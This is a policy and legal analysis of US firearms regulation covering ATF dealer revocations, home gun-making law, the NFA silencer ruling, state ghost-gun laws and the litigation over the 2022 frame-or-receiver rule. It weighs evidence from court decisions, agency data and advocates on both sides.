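In June 2021, as homicides were rising sharply, the Biden administration announced what became known as the "zero tolerance" policy. The Trace (2025) reports that the policy directed ATF to revoke the licence of any dealer who had wilfully committed any of five serious violations: selling to a barred person, skipping a required background check, falsifying records, ignoring a trace request or refusing an inspection. ATF no longer had to wait for a second offence, though the statute still required wilfulness. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes an exception for extraordinary circumstances, such as a small dealer whose employee was secretly trafficking guns.

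Revocations rose sharply, though the counts differ. The Outdoor Wire's *ATF ‘Zero-Tolerance’ Report Shows Imperative of Trump’s Decision to Ditch Policy*, an account of the industry's objections, reports that ATF recommended 88 revocations after inspections in 2022 and 157 in 2023. The Trace (2024) counted 173 for 2023. ATF's own total for fiscal 2024 was 195, according to its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). ProPublica's figures are for licences actually revoked. A recommendation may take months to become a revocation, and some cases end in a settlement or with the owner giving up the licence.

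| Year | Compliance inspections | Revocations recommended | Licences revoked (ProPublica) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6,660 | – | fewer than 50 |
| 2022 | – | 88 | – |
| 2023 | 8,689 | 157 or 173 | 181 |
| 2024 | 9,696 | 195 | 183 |
| 2025 | 8,472 | 83 | 56 |

Even at its peak, the policy led ATF to recommend revocation in only about 2 per cent of inspections. Dealers said that ATF was punishing honest mistakes. A former manager of a pawn shop in Sheridan, Colorado, told The Trace that his shop lost its licence over a missing background check. He said the shop had run the check, but an employee had written the wrong reference number on the forms. The Raleigh shop that sold the Connecticut pistol lost its licence in 2023 for selling a different handgun to an 18-year-old woman when the state's minimum age was 21. Its owner says he reported that sale himself.

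ATF softened the policy in August 2024. The Trump administration repealed it on 7 April 2025, according to a notice quoted in *Yet Another Biden ATF Policy Falls* (America's 1st Freedom). Under the replacement, issued in May 2025, revocation is no longer automatic, and officials must consider the licensee's intent, his record, whether he reported the problem himself and whether he still threatens public safety (ATF, 2025). ATF also invited dealers who had lost their licences to reapply. The Smoking Gun, Everytown's site about the gun industry, cites a CNN investigation that found nearly a dozen such shops selling guns again. One had falsified records to hide transfers to a barred buyer.

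Licence revocations fell by 69 per cent in 2025, according to ProPublica. Inspectors still recommended revocation in about 1 per cent of inspections that year, half the 2024 rate but nearly twice the average for 2010 to 2022. The number of warning conferences rose from 214 to 547, so ATF seems to have downgraded some cases to warning conferences rather than dropping them.

### Evidence on crime

The best evidence that tracing helps solve crimes comes from individual cases like the one in Connecticut, where a serial number led investigators to a ring they might not otherwise have found. Such cases can't show how often tracing helps. ATF counts a trace as successful if it identifies a buyer, who may know nothing useful, and its figures don't show how many traces led to an arrest or conviction.

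Investigators also combine traces with other evidence, so it is hard to tell how much serial numbers contribute on their own. ATF runs a national database of images of fired cartridge cases, which can link two shootings to the same gun even if the gun has no serial number and has not been recovered. In fiscal 2025 it produced 193,269 leads. A trafficking prosecution may rely on cartridge cases, traces, phone records and informants.

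Showing that marking guns prevents crime is even harder. Marking could plausibly deter people from buying guns for criminals, since they know police can trace the guns back to them. But licensed manufacturers have had to number every gun since 1968, so researchers have no modern group of unnumbered factory guns for comparison. Congress has also restricted the release of detailed trace data since 2003, which limits what outside researchers can test.

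ATF inspections find violations more often when they target businesses considered high-risk. The inspector general compared 362 visits to businesses on the field divisions' high-risk lists with all inspections since 2010. About 76 per cent of the high-risk visits led to some action over violations, against 33 per cent of all inspections. Brady says its own method is 4.5 times as likely as random selection to identify a problem dealer. Both comparisons measure rule-breaking, and a large shop may have more violations simply because it fills in more forms. Only 1 per cent of the high-risk visits ended in a recommendation to revoke the business's licence, not much above the usual rate.

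ATF officials told the auditors that a shop can keep perfect records and still sell many guns that later turn up at crime scenes. If that is common, paperwork inspections will miss some of the shops that supply criminals. Inspections might still help by making it riskier for staff to ignore suspicious buyers, but neither comparison tests that.

Revocations rose under the zero tolerance policy and then fell, but homicide trends don't clearly show whether the policy worked. Homicides began to fall after 2021, and ProPublica's reporting suggests that the crackdown on illegal gun sales helped. But criminologists also credit the recovery from the pandemic and better relations between police and the public, and homicides fell further in 2025, after the repeal. Supporters reply that trafficked guns can take up to about three years to reach a crime scene, so the effects of adopting or ending the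 policy would be delayed. Bearing Arms' *Anti-Gun Media Does Some Myth-Making About Biden's 'Zero Tolerance' Policy* (2026) argues that there is no real evidence the policy improved public safety and that few of the dealers ever faced criminal charges. The lack of charges is weak evidence either way, since a careless dealer can supply traffickers without joining them.

The policy may also have discouraged dealers from reporting trafficking. Daryl McCormick, a retired ATF agent who led the agency's work in Ohio, told ProPublica that dealers are among the best sources of tips and may report less if they fear for their licences. ATF's published figures don't count tips from dealers, so they don't measure this effect.

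A better test would compare areas where ATF revoked licences with similar areas where it didn't, and count how many recently sold guns police recovered in each before and after. ATF has the trace and inspection records to attempt this. When the inspector general's auditors asked how ATF knew that its warning signs identified the right dealers, officials called the signs "self-evident" and could not produce a test of them. The public has less data than before, because the latest monthly figures on ATF's *Firearms Compliance Inspection Results* page were from December 2024 when ATF updated it in January 2026.

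## What a person may make at home without a licence

Someone who builds an ordinary rifle or pistol at home for his own use needs no federal licence. He doesn't have to pass a background check, put a serial number on the gun or tell ATF about it. Federal law doesn't limit how many guns he makes in a year. He may start with raw metal or assemble parts around a finished receiver. If he buys the receiver from a dealer, it already has a number and the dealer must run a background check, so police may be able to trace the gun to him. If he makes the receiver himself, they usually can't trace it.

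The 2022 rule on kits and unfinished parts left this freedom in place. Giffords, a gun-control group that welcomed the rule, notes that it doesn't restrict making guns at home for people who may lawfully buy and own them.

### Who may not make a gun, and which guns

Federal law bars felons and certain other people from possessing guns, so a felon who builds a rifle breaks the law as soon as he has a working receiver. But no official or dealer first runs a check that might stop him. In 2017 a California man who was barred from having guns carried out a mass shooting with two rifles he had assembled from parts ordered online.

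The group of people barred from having guns may be shrinking. Diaz reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department published a final rule to restore gun rights to some people with felony convictions, with exceptions for offences such as domestic violence and gang crime. Anyone who regains the right to have a gun under federal law can also make one. Federal law also bars most people under 18 from having a handgun, including a home-made one.

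People who make guns at home also may not make one that security equipment would miss. The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 requires every gun to set off a walk-through metal detector at least as well as a test object containing 3.7 ounces of steel, and its major parts must show up accurately on an airport X-ray machine. In 2024, Congress extended the Act until 2031. The Act mainly affects guns made almost entirely of plastic, since a plastic-framed pistol with an ordinary steel barrel and slide easily passes.

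People may not make machine guns at home either. The 1986 ban covers converting an ordinary rifle as well as building a machine gun from scratch, and the legal definition includes small parts designed solely to make another gun fire automatically. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ban against a man who had built machine guns at home. He argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce didn't extend to guns that had never been on the market. The court disagreed, because home-made machine guns could affect the national market that Congress was trying to suppress. So people are free to make ordinary guns at home more because Congress has chosen to allow it than because of any settled limit on its power.

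A less familiar rule restricts the use of imported parts in certain semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, so that people can't assemble at home a gun that would be illegal to import. Anyone who makes guns to sell regularly for a living must get a licence first.

### When customers use a shop's machines

Few hobbyists own a machine that can finish a rifle receiver accurately, so some workshops began letting customers use theirs. The customer would bring an unfinished receiver and press the button that started an automatic mill. This let the customer and the shop claim that he had made his own gun on a rented machine.

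ATF rejected this arrangement in Ruling 2015-1, issued in January 2015. Under the ruling, the shop counts as the manufacturer even if the customer operates the tools, because the shop controls the tools and who may use them. ATF also counts handing back the finished receiver as distributing a gun. The shop therefore needs a manufacturer's licence and must put a serial number on each receiver and record it. The ruling expressly covers associations and societies, so a shop can't avoid it by becoming a members' club. A gunsmith with only a dealer's licence can't finish receivers for customers either.

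The case for the ruling is strongest when the customer only presses a start button, because the shop does nearly everything a factory does and could otherwise turn out hundreds of unnumbered receivers a year. The case is weaker when a customer spends a day cutting the metal himself on a hand-operated mill. He has done the skilled work, but the shop still counts as the manufacturer because the ruling depends on who controls the equipment.

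ATF's reasoning also fits awkwardly with the statute, which defines a manufacturer as someone who aims to earn a livelihood and profit by selling or distributing the guns he makes. A shop that charges by the hour earns its money from machine time, and the customer owns the metal throughout. ATF answers that returning the receiver to the customer is distribution. That reading is plausible for a commercial shop, but it would be harder to apply to a non-profit workshop where members make furniture and, occasionally, a receiver. A friend who lends his garage for nothing isn't running a business, so the person who does the work there is the maker. ATF's reasoning also doesn't cover a customer who buys a mill and takes it home, because the shop no longer controls the machine.

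An ATF ruling is only the agency's reading of the statute, and courts can disagree with it. Prosecutors brought a case against Joseph Roh, whose California business let customers press the button on its machines. In 2019 the judge said in a tentative ruling that the part Roh's machines finished, the lower half of an AR-15 rifle, didn't meet ATF's definition of a receiver at the time. The two sides then made a plea deal, so the judge never issued a final decision. ATF has since named that part as the AR-15's receiver in its 2022 rule.

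### When a dealer takes in a home-made gun

A home-made gun enters the record system when a licensed business acquires it, for example when a gun shop buys it from the owner. The dealer must add a serial number within seven days. According to ATF's *Questions and Answers* on the 2022 rule, this number begins with a short form of his licence number, followed by a number he has used on no other gun. He enters "Privately Made Firearm" or "PMF" in his records where the manufacturer's name would normally go.

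If the maker has already engraved a number that is deep and large enough, the dealer can keep it and add his licence number in front. He can't cut a number directly into a plastic frame, because it would be too easy to remove, so dealers usually put it on a metal plate permanently embedded in the plastic. He can have somebody else do the engraving, but only on the spot and under his direct supervision. A dealer who can't get a gun marked properly must not take it into stock.

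A gunsmith who repairs a home-made gun and returns it the same day doesn't have to mark or record it. If he keeps it overnight, he must do both. He doesn't have to run a background check when he returns the gun to the person who brought it in, but he must run one if he gives it to anyone else.

If police recover the gun, they can use the number to find the dealer who marked it, and his records show who brought it in and who bought it. The marking doesn't identify the maker, since the person who brought the gun in may be its third or fourth owner. The rule still gives police a starting point they wouldn't otherwise have, and it prevents licensed shops from selling unnumbered guns made after 1968. It has no effect on home-made guns that never pass through a shop.

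### Silencers and short-barrelled guns

Until 2026, the freedom to make guns at home did not cover weapons regulated by the National Firearms Act. *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, describes the rules for making a silencer or a short-barrelled rifle. The maker had to send ATF an application with his fingerprints, photograph and a description of the weapon, notify the chief local law enforcement officer, pay $200, and wait for approval before starting work. The finished weapon had to have a serial number and be listed in ATF's central register, and he had to keep proof of registration. Breaking these rules could bring up to ten years in prison.

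In 1934 Congress doubted its power to regulate guns that never crossed a state line, so it wrote the law as a tax. The $200 tax, about $5,000 in today's money, was meant to be prohibitive. Because it never rose with inflation, it deterred fewer people each decade, and by 2026 the register listed about 6.9 million silencers.

The 2025 law that cut the tax to zero took effect on 1 January 2026 but left the application and registration rules in place. Gun-rights groups sued on 4 July 2025, the day President Trump signed the law, and Texas and 14 other states joined the case.

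The Supreme Court had upheld the Act in 1937 as a tax, and on 5 August 2026 Judge Hendrix held that the registration rules couldn't outlast the tax. The government had argued that registration still supported the yearly tax on businesses that trade in these weapons, and that Congress could have passed the rules under its power over interstate commerce. A 1994 Fifth Circuit decision had accepted the commerce argument, but Hendrix found that it conflicted with the court's older decisions, which take priority. He wouldn't uphold the Act under a power that Congress hadn't invoked.

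The plaintiffs had also argued that the rules violated the Second Amendment, but Hendrix didn't decide that question. Reason's *A federal judge rejects NFA regulations* (2026) notes that the decision is about the limits of federal power rather than gun rights. Hendrix wrote that any repair "must come from Congress, not this Court". Under his reasoning, Congress could try again by restoring a tax or by relying openly on its commerce power.

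Hendrix's order covered only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers, and it covered customers only in their dealings with the plaintiffs. A member of Gun Owners of America could therefore make a silencer at home without applying to ATF, but someone who had only bought one from a plaintiff company still had to apply before making another. He refused to include members' relatives living in the same house, because the plaintiffs had given no reason to cover them.

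### From one court order to a national policy

Hendrix gave the government seven days to ask a higher court to suspend the order. The government didn't ask, according to Lickenbrock's *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (2026), published on Everytown's site about the gun industry. On 11 August a group of Republican members of Congress urged the Justice Department not to appeal. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Daines (2026), they argued that it made no sense to apply the rules to one gun owner and not to his neighbour because of a club membership. In September, CBS News reported, citing unnamed sources, that the president had ordered the department not to appeal (*Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits*, 2026).

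In an open letter published on 9 October, ATF stopped enforcing the approval and registration rules for home makers as well as buyers, except in the roughly 15 states whose own laws rely on the federal process. ATF (2026) described this as enforcement discretion, meaning that it chose not to apply the Act even though its text is unchanged.

| Weapon made at home | Federal rules until the end of 2025 | Federal rules since 9 October 2026 |
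|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rifle, shotgun or pistol | No approval, number or registration | No change |
| Silencer, short-barrelled gun or disguised gun | $200 tax, prior approval, serial number and registration | No tax; ATF doesn't enforce the other rules, except in about 15 states |
| Destructive device, such as a grenade | $200 tax, prior approval, serial number and registration | No change |
| Machine gun | Ban on making new ones for private use | No change |

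The Associated Press reported that buyers must still pass a background check, but that check applies to purchases from licensed dealers. A person who makes a silencer doesn't buy one, so in most states he no longer undergoes any federal check. He must still be legally allowed to have a gun, because the Gun Control Act counts a silencer as a firearm. The dealer's marking rule exempts weapons on the federal register, so since the change, a dealer who takes in an unregistered home-made silencer would apparently have to put a serial number on it.

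Relying on the new policy carries a risk. Lickenbrock (2026), in *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*, quotes ATF's warning that enforcement could resume if Congress imposed a new tax, a court overturned the order or the department changed its mind. Unregistered weapons would then be contraband, and federal law generally doesn't allow owners to register them late. The Act makes it a crime to possess such a weapon as well as to make one, so a person who builds a silencer in 2026 could later be prosecuted for keeping it. ATF says it will run the registration system "on a voluntary basis", which suggests that a cautious maker can still register. The members of Congress had foreseen this problem and also asked the department to change the regulations formally.

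Supporters mostly argue from liberty and fairness. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach says in *Kobach court win ends registration of firearm suppressors* (2026) that Americans shouldn't need federal permission to fit an accessory that protects their hearing. ATF director Robert Cekada told the Associated Press that a single national policy was fairer than a confusing patchwork.

Critics object to the policy and to how the government adopted it. John Feinblatt, Everytown's president, accused Cekada of picking and choosing which gun laws to enforce. The objection has some force because Hendrix had declined to issue a nationwide order. He noted that similar cases were pending in Missouri and Kentucky and thought it better to let other courts consider the question. The Justice Department had been defending the Act in both states. Since it didn't appeal in Texas, no higher court will review the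 decision its national policy is based on.

Lickenbrock (2026), in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA “Liberty and Justice For All”*, expects more people to make their own untraceable silencers and short-barrelled guns. He lists five mass shootings with short-barrelled AR-15s, including those in Dayton, Boulder and Nashville. These show that such guns can be deadly, but all five happened while the registration rules were in force, so they don't show how much harm registration prevented. Supporters of non-enforcement can't show that registration prevented no harm. The policy is too new to have produced useful crime data, and unregistered home-made weapons will be hard to count.

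Some state laws refer to the federal rules and no longer work as intended. Alaska was one of the states that won the Texas case, and in mid-October its acting attorney general, Cori Mills, asked the next legislature to fix inconsistencies between state and federal gun law, Newsroom America reports. A silencer company in Johnson County, Texas, has extended the argument about federal power to licensing by suing ATF, claiming that Congress can't require a federal licence for business within one state (Dickerson, 2026, *Suppressor maker*). The Gun Control Act is harder to challenge than the 1934 law, because Congress did tie it to interstate commerce.

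### State rules for home makers

States can regulate home makers even where federal law doesn't. Giffords counts 17 states, plus the District of Columbia, with laws that at least partly regulate ghost guns. They include New York, Illinois and Washington, as well as less obvious ones such as Maine and Nevada. Not all of them require home makers to put serial numbers on their guns, since some of the laws deal mainly with the sale of unfinished parts.

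California regulates home making in unusual detail. Since July 2018, anyone who wants to make or assemble a gun there has had to ask the state's Department of Justice for a serial number first. The department issues the number only after checking that the applicant may lawfully have a gun. The maker must put the number on the gun within ten days of finishing it and then notify the department. If the frame is plastic, the maker must embed a piece of steel that carries the number. People who already owned unnumbered guns had until the start of 2019 to apply for numbers.

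California also forbids the maker to sell or transfer the gun, so a maker who obeys the law still has it unless someone has stolen it. The state's record is therefore more useful than an ordinary trace, which ends with a first buyer who may have sold the gun years ago.

The state has since tightened these rules. Laws passed in 2022 require a state licence for anyone who makes more than three guns in a calendar year. People without a manufacturer's licence may not use a 3D printer or a computer-controlled mill to make guns. Since January 2024, it has also been a crime to knowingly have a gun without a valid serial number. This rule makes enforcement easier because police who find an unnumbered gun don't have to prove who made it or when.

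Connecticut has a similar system, under which a home maker gets a number from the state and engraves it on the gun. Colorado went further in 2023 by allowing only licensed manufacturers to make frames or receivers, though residents can still assemble a gun around a numbered receiver. People who already had unnumbered guns were given until the start of 2024 to get a licensed dealer to mark them.

Even strict proposals usually let hobbyists make guns. Giffords' model for a strong state law would limit how many guns an unlicensed person can make each year, ban that person from selling them and require serial numbers, but would still allow assembling guns for personal use. Gun-rights groups object to having to get permission at all. They argue that a right to keep arms includes a right to make them, and that the state shouldn't be able to list the people who use that right.

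Judges have disagreed about these laws. In 2022 a federal judge in Delaware blocked that state's bans on making and possessing guns without serial numbers, finding no historical tradition to support them. In 2024 a federal judge in Colorado refused to block Colorado's law. The Fifth Circuit's *Deare* decision on gun sales binds courts only in the circuit's three states, none of which is on Giffords' list.

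It is hard to measure whether the state laws reduce crime. Giffords says the ghost gun problem has grown worse in states with strong gun laws, where people who can't buy guns legally have the most reason to get them another way. If so, a simple comparison of states would make these laws look ineffective even if they helped, because the states with the worst problem are more likely to pass them. A person planning a crime is unlikely to apply for a serial number, so the laws probably do more by restricting what shops may sell and letting police seize unnumbered guns than by changing what determined criminals make at home.

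## Gun kits and unfinished parts sold to home makers

A shop that sells finished pistols must keep records and run background checks on its buyers. For years before 2022, other companies did neither when they mailed customers almost everything needed to build a pistol, and they said this was legal.

Kit sellers based their argument on the definition of a firearm. The 1968 Act covers weapons and their frames or receivers. A company that stopped work on a frame shortly before it would function said it was selling a piece of plastic, which anyone may sell without a licence. A customer who finished the frame and built a pistol around it was making a gun for his own use, so he needed no licence either. On this reading nobody broke the law, yet the customer had a working gun that no licensed business had recorded or given a serial number. A felon could order the same parts without a background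 check.

In the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the leading case on these products, Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted ATF's view that in 1968 the machinery, materials and designs cost too much for people to make guns reliably on their own. Reinforced plastics and 3D printing changed that, and kits came with most of the skilled work already done at the factory. Congress had left home makers alone when few people could make a gun, and kit companies later used that freedom to sell guns.

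Some kits lacked essential parts and took special equipment and a lot of time to finish, while others included everything. One of the best known was "Buy Build Shoot", a pistol kit from the Nevada company Polymer80. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes.

A company could ask ATF whether a part counted as a firearm by sending in a sample, which ATF would compare with a finished gun of the same type. The trade called parts that fell short "80 per cent" receivers, although the percentage has no legal meaning. These decisions did not settle whether a box of parts could be a firearm when the frame inside, taken alone, was not. ATF thought it could, and in December 2020, before it had proposed any new rule, its agents searched Polymer80's premises on the ground that the company's kits were already firearms.

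### Counting ghost guns

The yearly counts come from police, who send details of guns to ATF for tracing and mark some as suspected privately made firearms. ATF published the figures up to 2021 with its 2022 rule and the later ones in its studies of gun trafficking, the last of which appeared in January 2025.

| Year | Suspected privately made firearms that police reported to ATF |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,552 |
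| 2018 | 3,960 |
| 2019 | 7,517 |
| 2020 | 10,109 |
| 2021 | 19,344 |
| 2022 | 25,785 |
| 2023 | 27,490 |

ATF's two sets of figures don't match exactly. The trafficking studies give only 1,629 for 2017, the source of the "about 1,600" that the Supreme Court cited, but their 2021 figure of 19,273 is almost the same as the rule's. Depending on which 2017 figure is used, the count rose nearly eightfold or nearly twelvefold in four years.

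ATF believes the true total is higher than reported, because some police forces see no point in tracing a gun that has no serial number, and others record a home-made pistol as the product of the company whose design it copies. Officers also learned to recognise these guns and ATF encouraged police to report them, so the count would have risen even if the number of guns had stayed the same. Better reporting probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though. Police in Los Angeles, who keep their own tally, recorded about 800 ghost guns in 2020 and about 1,900 in 2021, and officers there are unlikely to have become twice as good at spotting them in a year.

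Even the 2023 figure is less than 5 per cent of the traces ATF ran in fiscal 2024. The share was much larger in some Californian cities. The counts also include guns that owners printed or machined from raw material, so they don't show how many began as kits.

### What the 2022 rule changed

ATF's rule took effect on 24 August 2022 and changed two definitions. A "firearm" now includes a kit of weapon parts that is designed to become a working gun or that a person can "readily" complete or convert into one. A "frame or receiver" now includes a partially complete one that meets the same test.

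Whether an object counts as a firearm then depends on the word "readily". ATF considers how long the conversion takes, how difficult it is, what expertise and equipment it needs, whether the other parts are available, what it costs, how much has to change and whether it is feasible. The list of eight factors isn't complete, and ATF didn't assign them weights or set a conversion time below which an object counts as a firearm.

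The rule exempts raw material. Liquid plastic or an unformed block of metal isn't a receiver, and a piece of work becomes one only when it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon.

ATF may also consider what the seller supplies with the part, including tools, templates, instructions and marketing material. In a September 2022 letter to dealers, it showed two unfinished receivers, one alone and one with a drilling guide and drill bits. Only the second counted as a firearm. The same piece of metal can be classified differently depending on what comes with it, because ATF's test is how easily the buyer can finish the part.

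A company whose kits meet the test needs a licence and has the same marking and record-keeping duties as any other gun manufacturer. In practice, buyers now have to get these kits through a licensed shop and pass a background check, as they would for a finished pistol. A buyer may still build the gun at home, but police can trace it to him if they later find it at a crime scene.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

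Manufacturers, home gunsmiths and gun-rights groups sued before ATF could start enforcing the rule. In 2023 Judge O'Connor struck down the entire rule, and the Fifth Circuit largely agreed, holding that the Act doesn't cover gun kits, however complete. The Supreme Court let ATF keep enforcing the rule while the case continued. On 26 March 2025, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit 7–2.

The plaintiffs argued that ATF could never regulate kits or unfinished frames, rather than challenging its authority over a particular product, so they would lose if the Act covered even some of these products. Gorsuch, writing for the majority, could therefore test the rule on the most complete products in the record, both from Polymer80.

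Gorsuch began with the word "weapon". He argued that people often use the name of a manufactured thing before it is finished. An author may ask a friend's opinion of her novel while it is still a manuscript, and someone may say he bought a table at IKEA before he has assembled it. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. He thought the purpose of the pistol kit was just as obvious, and added that its name "says it all".

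He also used the Act to judge what counts as "readily". Its definition expressly includes starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events and can't normally fire a bullet. They can meet the definition only because someone can readily convert them, and an appeals court had found that a person with no special knowledge could do so in less than an hour. By that standard, 21 minutes of work also counts as ready conversion.

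Gorsuch thought the plaintiffs' best argument was that Congress had written "combination of parts" into its definitions of silencers and destructive devices but not into its definition of an ordinary gun. He accepted that the definition of a gun must therefore be narrower, but he didn't think this proved that it excluded every kit.

For unfinished frames, Gorsuch looked to the Act's section on serial numbers, which requires a number on the "receiver or frame" of every firearm, including silencers, which have no ordinary frame. He reasoned that Congress must have used those words loosely there, and he saw no reason to read them more strictly a few sections away. ATF had also treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and the plaintiffs' lawyer told the justices that he did not object to that practice. Gorsuch thought this concession nearly decided the question.

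He didn't say how complete a kit must be to count as a weapon. He compared the problem to taking grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. Just as a pile of unfinished logs isn't a table, some kits are too incomplete to be weapons. He also declined to decide whether ATF may consider drilling guides and instructions.

Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried about honest sellers, because "the line is not entirely clear" and the penalties include prison. He was somewhat reassured that, for licensing, marking and record-keeping offences, the government must prove wilfulness, meaning that the seller knew he was breaking the law. For background-check offences it has to prove only that the seller knew the facts. Kavanaugh expected the government to keep to its statement in court that it would probably not charge a seller who didn't know he was breaking the law. Sonia Sotomayor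 was less worried, because a company in doubt can ask ATF to classify its product. She suggested that a company that didn't ask might appear to be breaking the law on purpose.

### The two dissents

Clarence Thomas thought the majority had rewritten the Act. He wrote that in ordinary speech a weapon is something to fight with, and nobody can fight with a box of unfinished parts. He also pointed out that Congress had put "readily be converted" in the clause about weapons but not in the next one, about frames and receivers. ATF had copied the phrase into the second clause. As recently as January 2021, the agency had told a New York court that an unfinished frame isn't a firearm simply because someone can readily convert it into one.

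That argument is stronger for loose frames than for kits. The clause on weapons contains the phrase about conversion, so a complete kit fits its wording fairly easily. For a frame sold on its own, the majority had to rely on how people talk about unfinished things and on ATF's earlier practice, and Thomas could show that ATF had changed its interpretation of the law.

He also warned that millions of AR-15 owners might be committing a felony if an unfinished thing counts as what it can readily become. Federal law treats the receiver of a machine gun as a machine gun, and an owner can convert an AR-15 to fire automatically, so its receiver might already count as one. Gorsuch replied that a different statute, with different wording, covers machine guns and that the government had disclaimed this reading. Thomas would in any case have applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous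 criminal law in the defendant's favour. A majority of the justices had applied it in 1992 for a company that sold a pistol with a kit for turning it into a short-barrelled rifle.

Both dissenters objected to the majority's test. Thomas imagined a law about motorcycles and a regulation that defined "motorcycle" as any motor vehicle. The definition would be plainly wrong, but it would survive if the government needed only one example that fitted the law. Samuel Alito complained that the parties had hardly argued about the test and wanted them to do so before the Court ruled. But he agreed that the Act covered both of the Polymer80 products, which he called "extreme situations". So eight of the nine justices accepted that the most complete kits and frames are firearms, and the serious disagreement was about less finished ones.

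### The August 2026 ruling

In the Supreme Court, the plaintiffs had argued only about the meaning of the Act, so the justices didn't decide whether the rule was constitutional. The case went back to O'Connor, and a Texas company, Defense Distributed, and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, argued that the rule was unconstitutional. On 17 August 2026 he ruled for them, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). He found that the rule was too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and that it violated the Second Amendment.

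O'Connor's vagueness analysis focused on the eight factors. *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, an account from the gun press by Josh C, reports O'Connor's conclusion that an open-ended list with no threshold left people to "guesswork and intuition". O'Connor also criticised the phrase "clearly identifiable", writing that an object becomes a firearm at "some unknown point" between a block of metal and a complete gun.

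Kavanaugh had noticed the same uncertainty but thought that the need to prove wilfulness would protect honest sellers. Defense Distributed could also ask ATF for a classification, as Sotomayor described. O'Connor thought a maker should be able to tell from the rule itself whether it covers a product. His ruling may be most vulnerable where a product closely resembles one that the justices discussed, because courts don't usually let people challenge a law as vague for others when it plainly covers their own conduct. Eric Tirschwell, the head of Everytown's legal arm, made a similar point in The Hayride's *Judge sides with Defense Distributed over gun 'frame or receiver' rules* (2026), saying that the Supreme Court had already applied the Act to the "vast majority" of kits that had been on the market. The justices held only that the Act covers "some" kits, including Polymer80's.

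The ruling could affect other laws. Stephen Halbrook, a lawyer who has written widely on the Second Amendment, notes that statutes also use the word "readily", and that some bans on "assault weapons" cover parts from which a person can readily assemble one. Knighton (2026), in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, quotes him as saying that courts may have to read the word strictly, especially if the Fifth Circuit upholds O'Connor. The 1968 Act covers any weapon that someone may "readily" convert, so if the word is too vague in a regulation, defendants will argue that it is too vague in the statute.

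The government apparently didn't dispute that the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms covers making and repairing guns. Defense Distributed (2025) told O'Connor in a brief that this was a change, since ATF had earlier denied that the rule affected any such right. The harder point was that the rule regulates sellers. A buyer may still build the gun and has to pass a background check only to get the parts. O'Connor thought that limiting access to the necessary parts itself burdened gun making. Tirschwell answered that nobody has a right to buy or sell an untraceable kit without a background check. The Fifth Circuit's ruling in *Deare* three months later helps O'Connor's side because it extends the amendment to gun sales.

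### Who is protected, and whether the ruling will last

O'Connor barred ATF from enforcing the two definitions against Defense Distributed or the foundation's current and future members. The Hayride reports that the order covers only certain Defense Distributed products, including its pistol frames, a build kit and an unfinished receiver. Other companies selling similar kits still have to follow the rule. Because the rule's duties fall on sellers, the order probably matters most to Defense Distributed and any dealers among the foundation's members. NRA-ILA called the result a "narrow but important win". O'Connor ruled for the government on three other claims, all under administrative law.

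It is unclear whether the Justice Department appealed. Everytown expected a prompt appeal, and Gun Owners of America urged the department not to file one. The government normally has 60 days to file a notice of appeal, and that period ended in mid-October. The department let Judge Hendrix's silencer ruling stand that same summer, but Reuters notes that it had continued to defend the ghost gun rule under President Trump.

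ATF could also change the rule. An executive order required it to review all its regulations for their effect on gun rights, and in the spring of 2026 it published a package of proposals that left out the frame or receiver rule. In May ATF said it was still conducting legal reviews of "more technically challenging rules" and would publish a proposal only if the review found that changes were needed. Any proposal would then need public comment, so a repeal would take at least months. A new definition might settle the complaint about vagueness, for example by setting a time limit, but not the Second Amendment claim, which applies to any rule that restricts the sale of these parts.

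### How common was home gunsmithing?

O'Connor wrote that making one's own guns was "common and indeed foundational to establishing our Nation". Joseph Greenlee, who represented the National Rifle Association in *VanDerStok*, gives the evidence for that view in *The American Tradition of Self-Made Arms* (2023). He traces the practice from the first colonies to the present, including the rebels' efforts to make their own arms during the Revolution, and argues that laws against making a gun for oneself are almost entirely recent.

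Brian DeLay disagrees. He is a historian at the University of California, Berkeley, who has given expert evidence for governments defending gun laws. In *The Myth of Continuity in American Gun Culture* (2025), he argues that few early Americans could make a gun. Making one took rare skills and good materials, most guns in the colonies came from Europe, and American gunsmiths spent much of their time on repairs. During the Revolution, the rebels ran so short of guns that they depended heavily on supplies from France.

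Both men could be right about much of this, because they are partly describing different people. A gunsmith who made rifles for his neighbours shows that Americans made guns, but he was running a business, so he isn't good evidence about householders who made their own. Many of these gunsmiths fitted imported locks, the firing mechanisms, to barrels and stocks. That supports DeLay's point that Americans seldom made a whole gun from scratch, but it also helps Defense Distributed, which claims a historical freedom to build arms with "acquired parts". Someone who bought a lock and fitted it to his own gun was doing something a little like building a kit.

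The legal effect of this history is less clear than either side suggests. The government tried to show a tradition of similar regulation by citing old laws that required gun makers to have barrels tested and laws on storing gunpowder. O'Connor rejected both because they were meant to prevent accidents, while ATF's rule is meant to make guns traceable. The testing laws are the closer match because, from 1805, Massachusetts required a tester to stamp each barrel that passed. But the stamp certified the barrel's safety and didn't help anyone find its owner.

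If DeLay is right that hardly anyone made guns at home, the lack of early laws on home-made guns means little, since legislators seldom regulate what is rare. The lack of laws counts for more if Greenlee is right, but it would still be weak evidence that legislators thought such laws were forbidden. In 1791 no police force traced guns and makers had no general duty to number them, so legislatures had no tracing system that home-made guns could evade.

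### Recoveries after the rule

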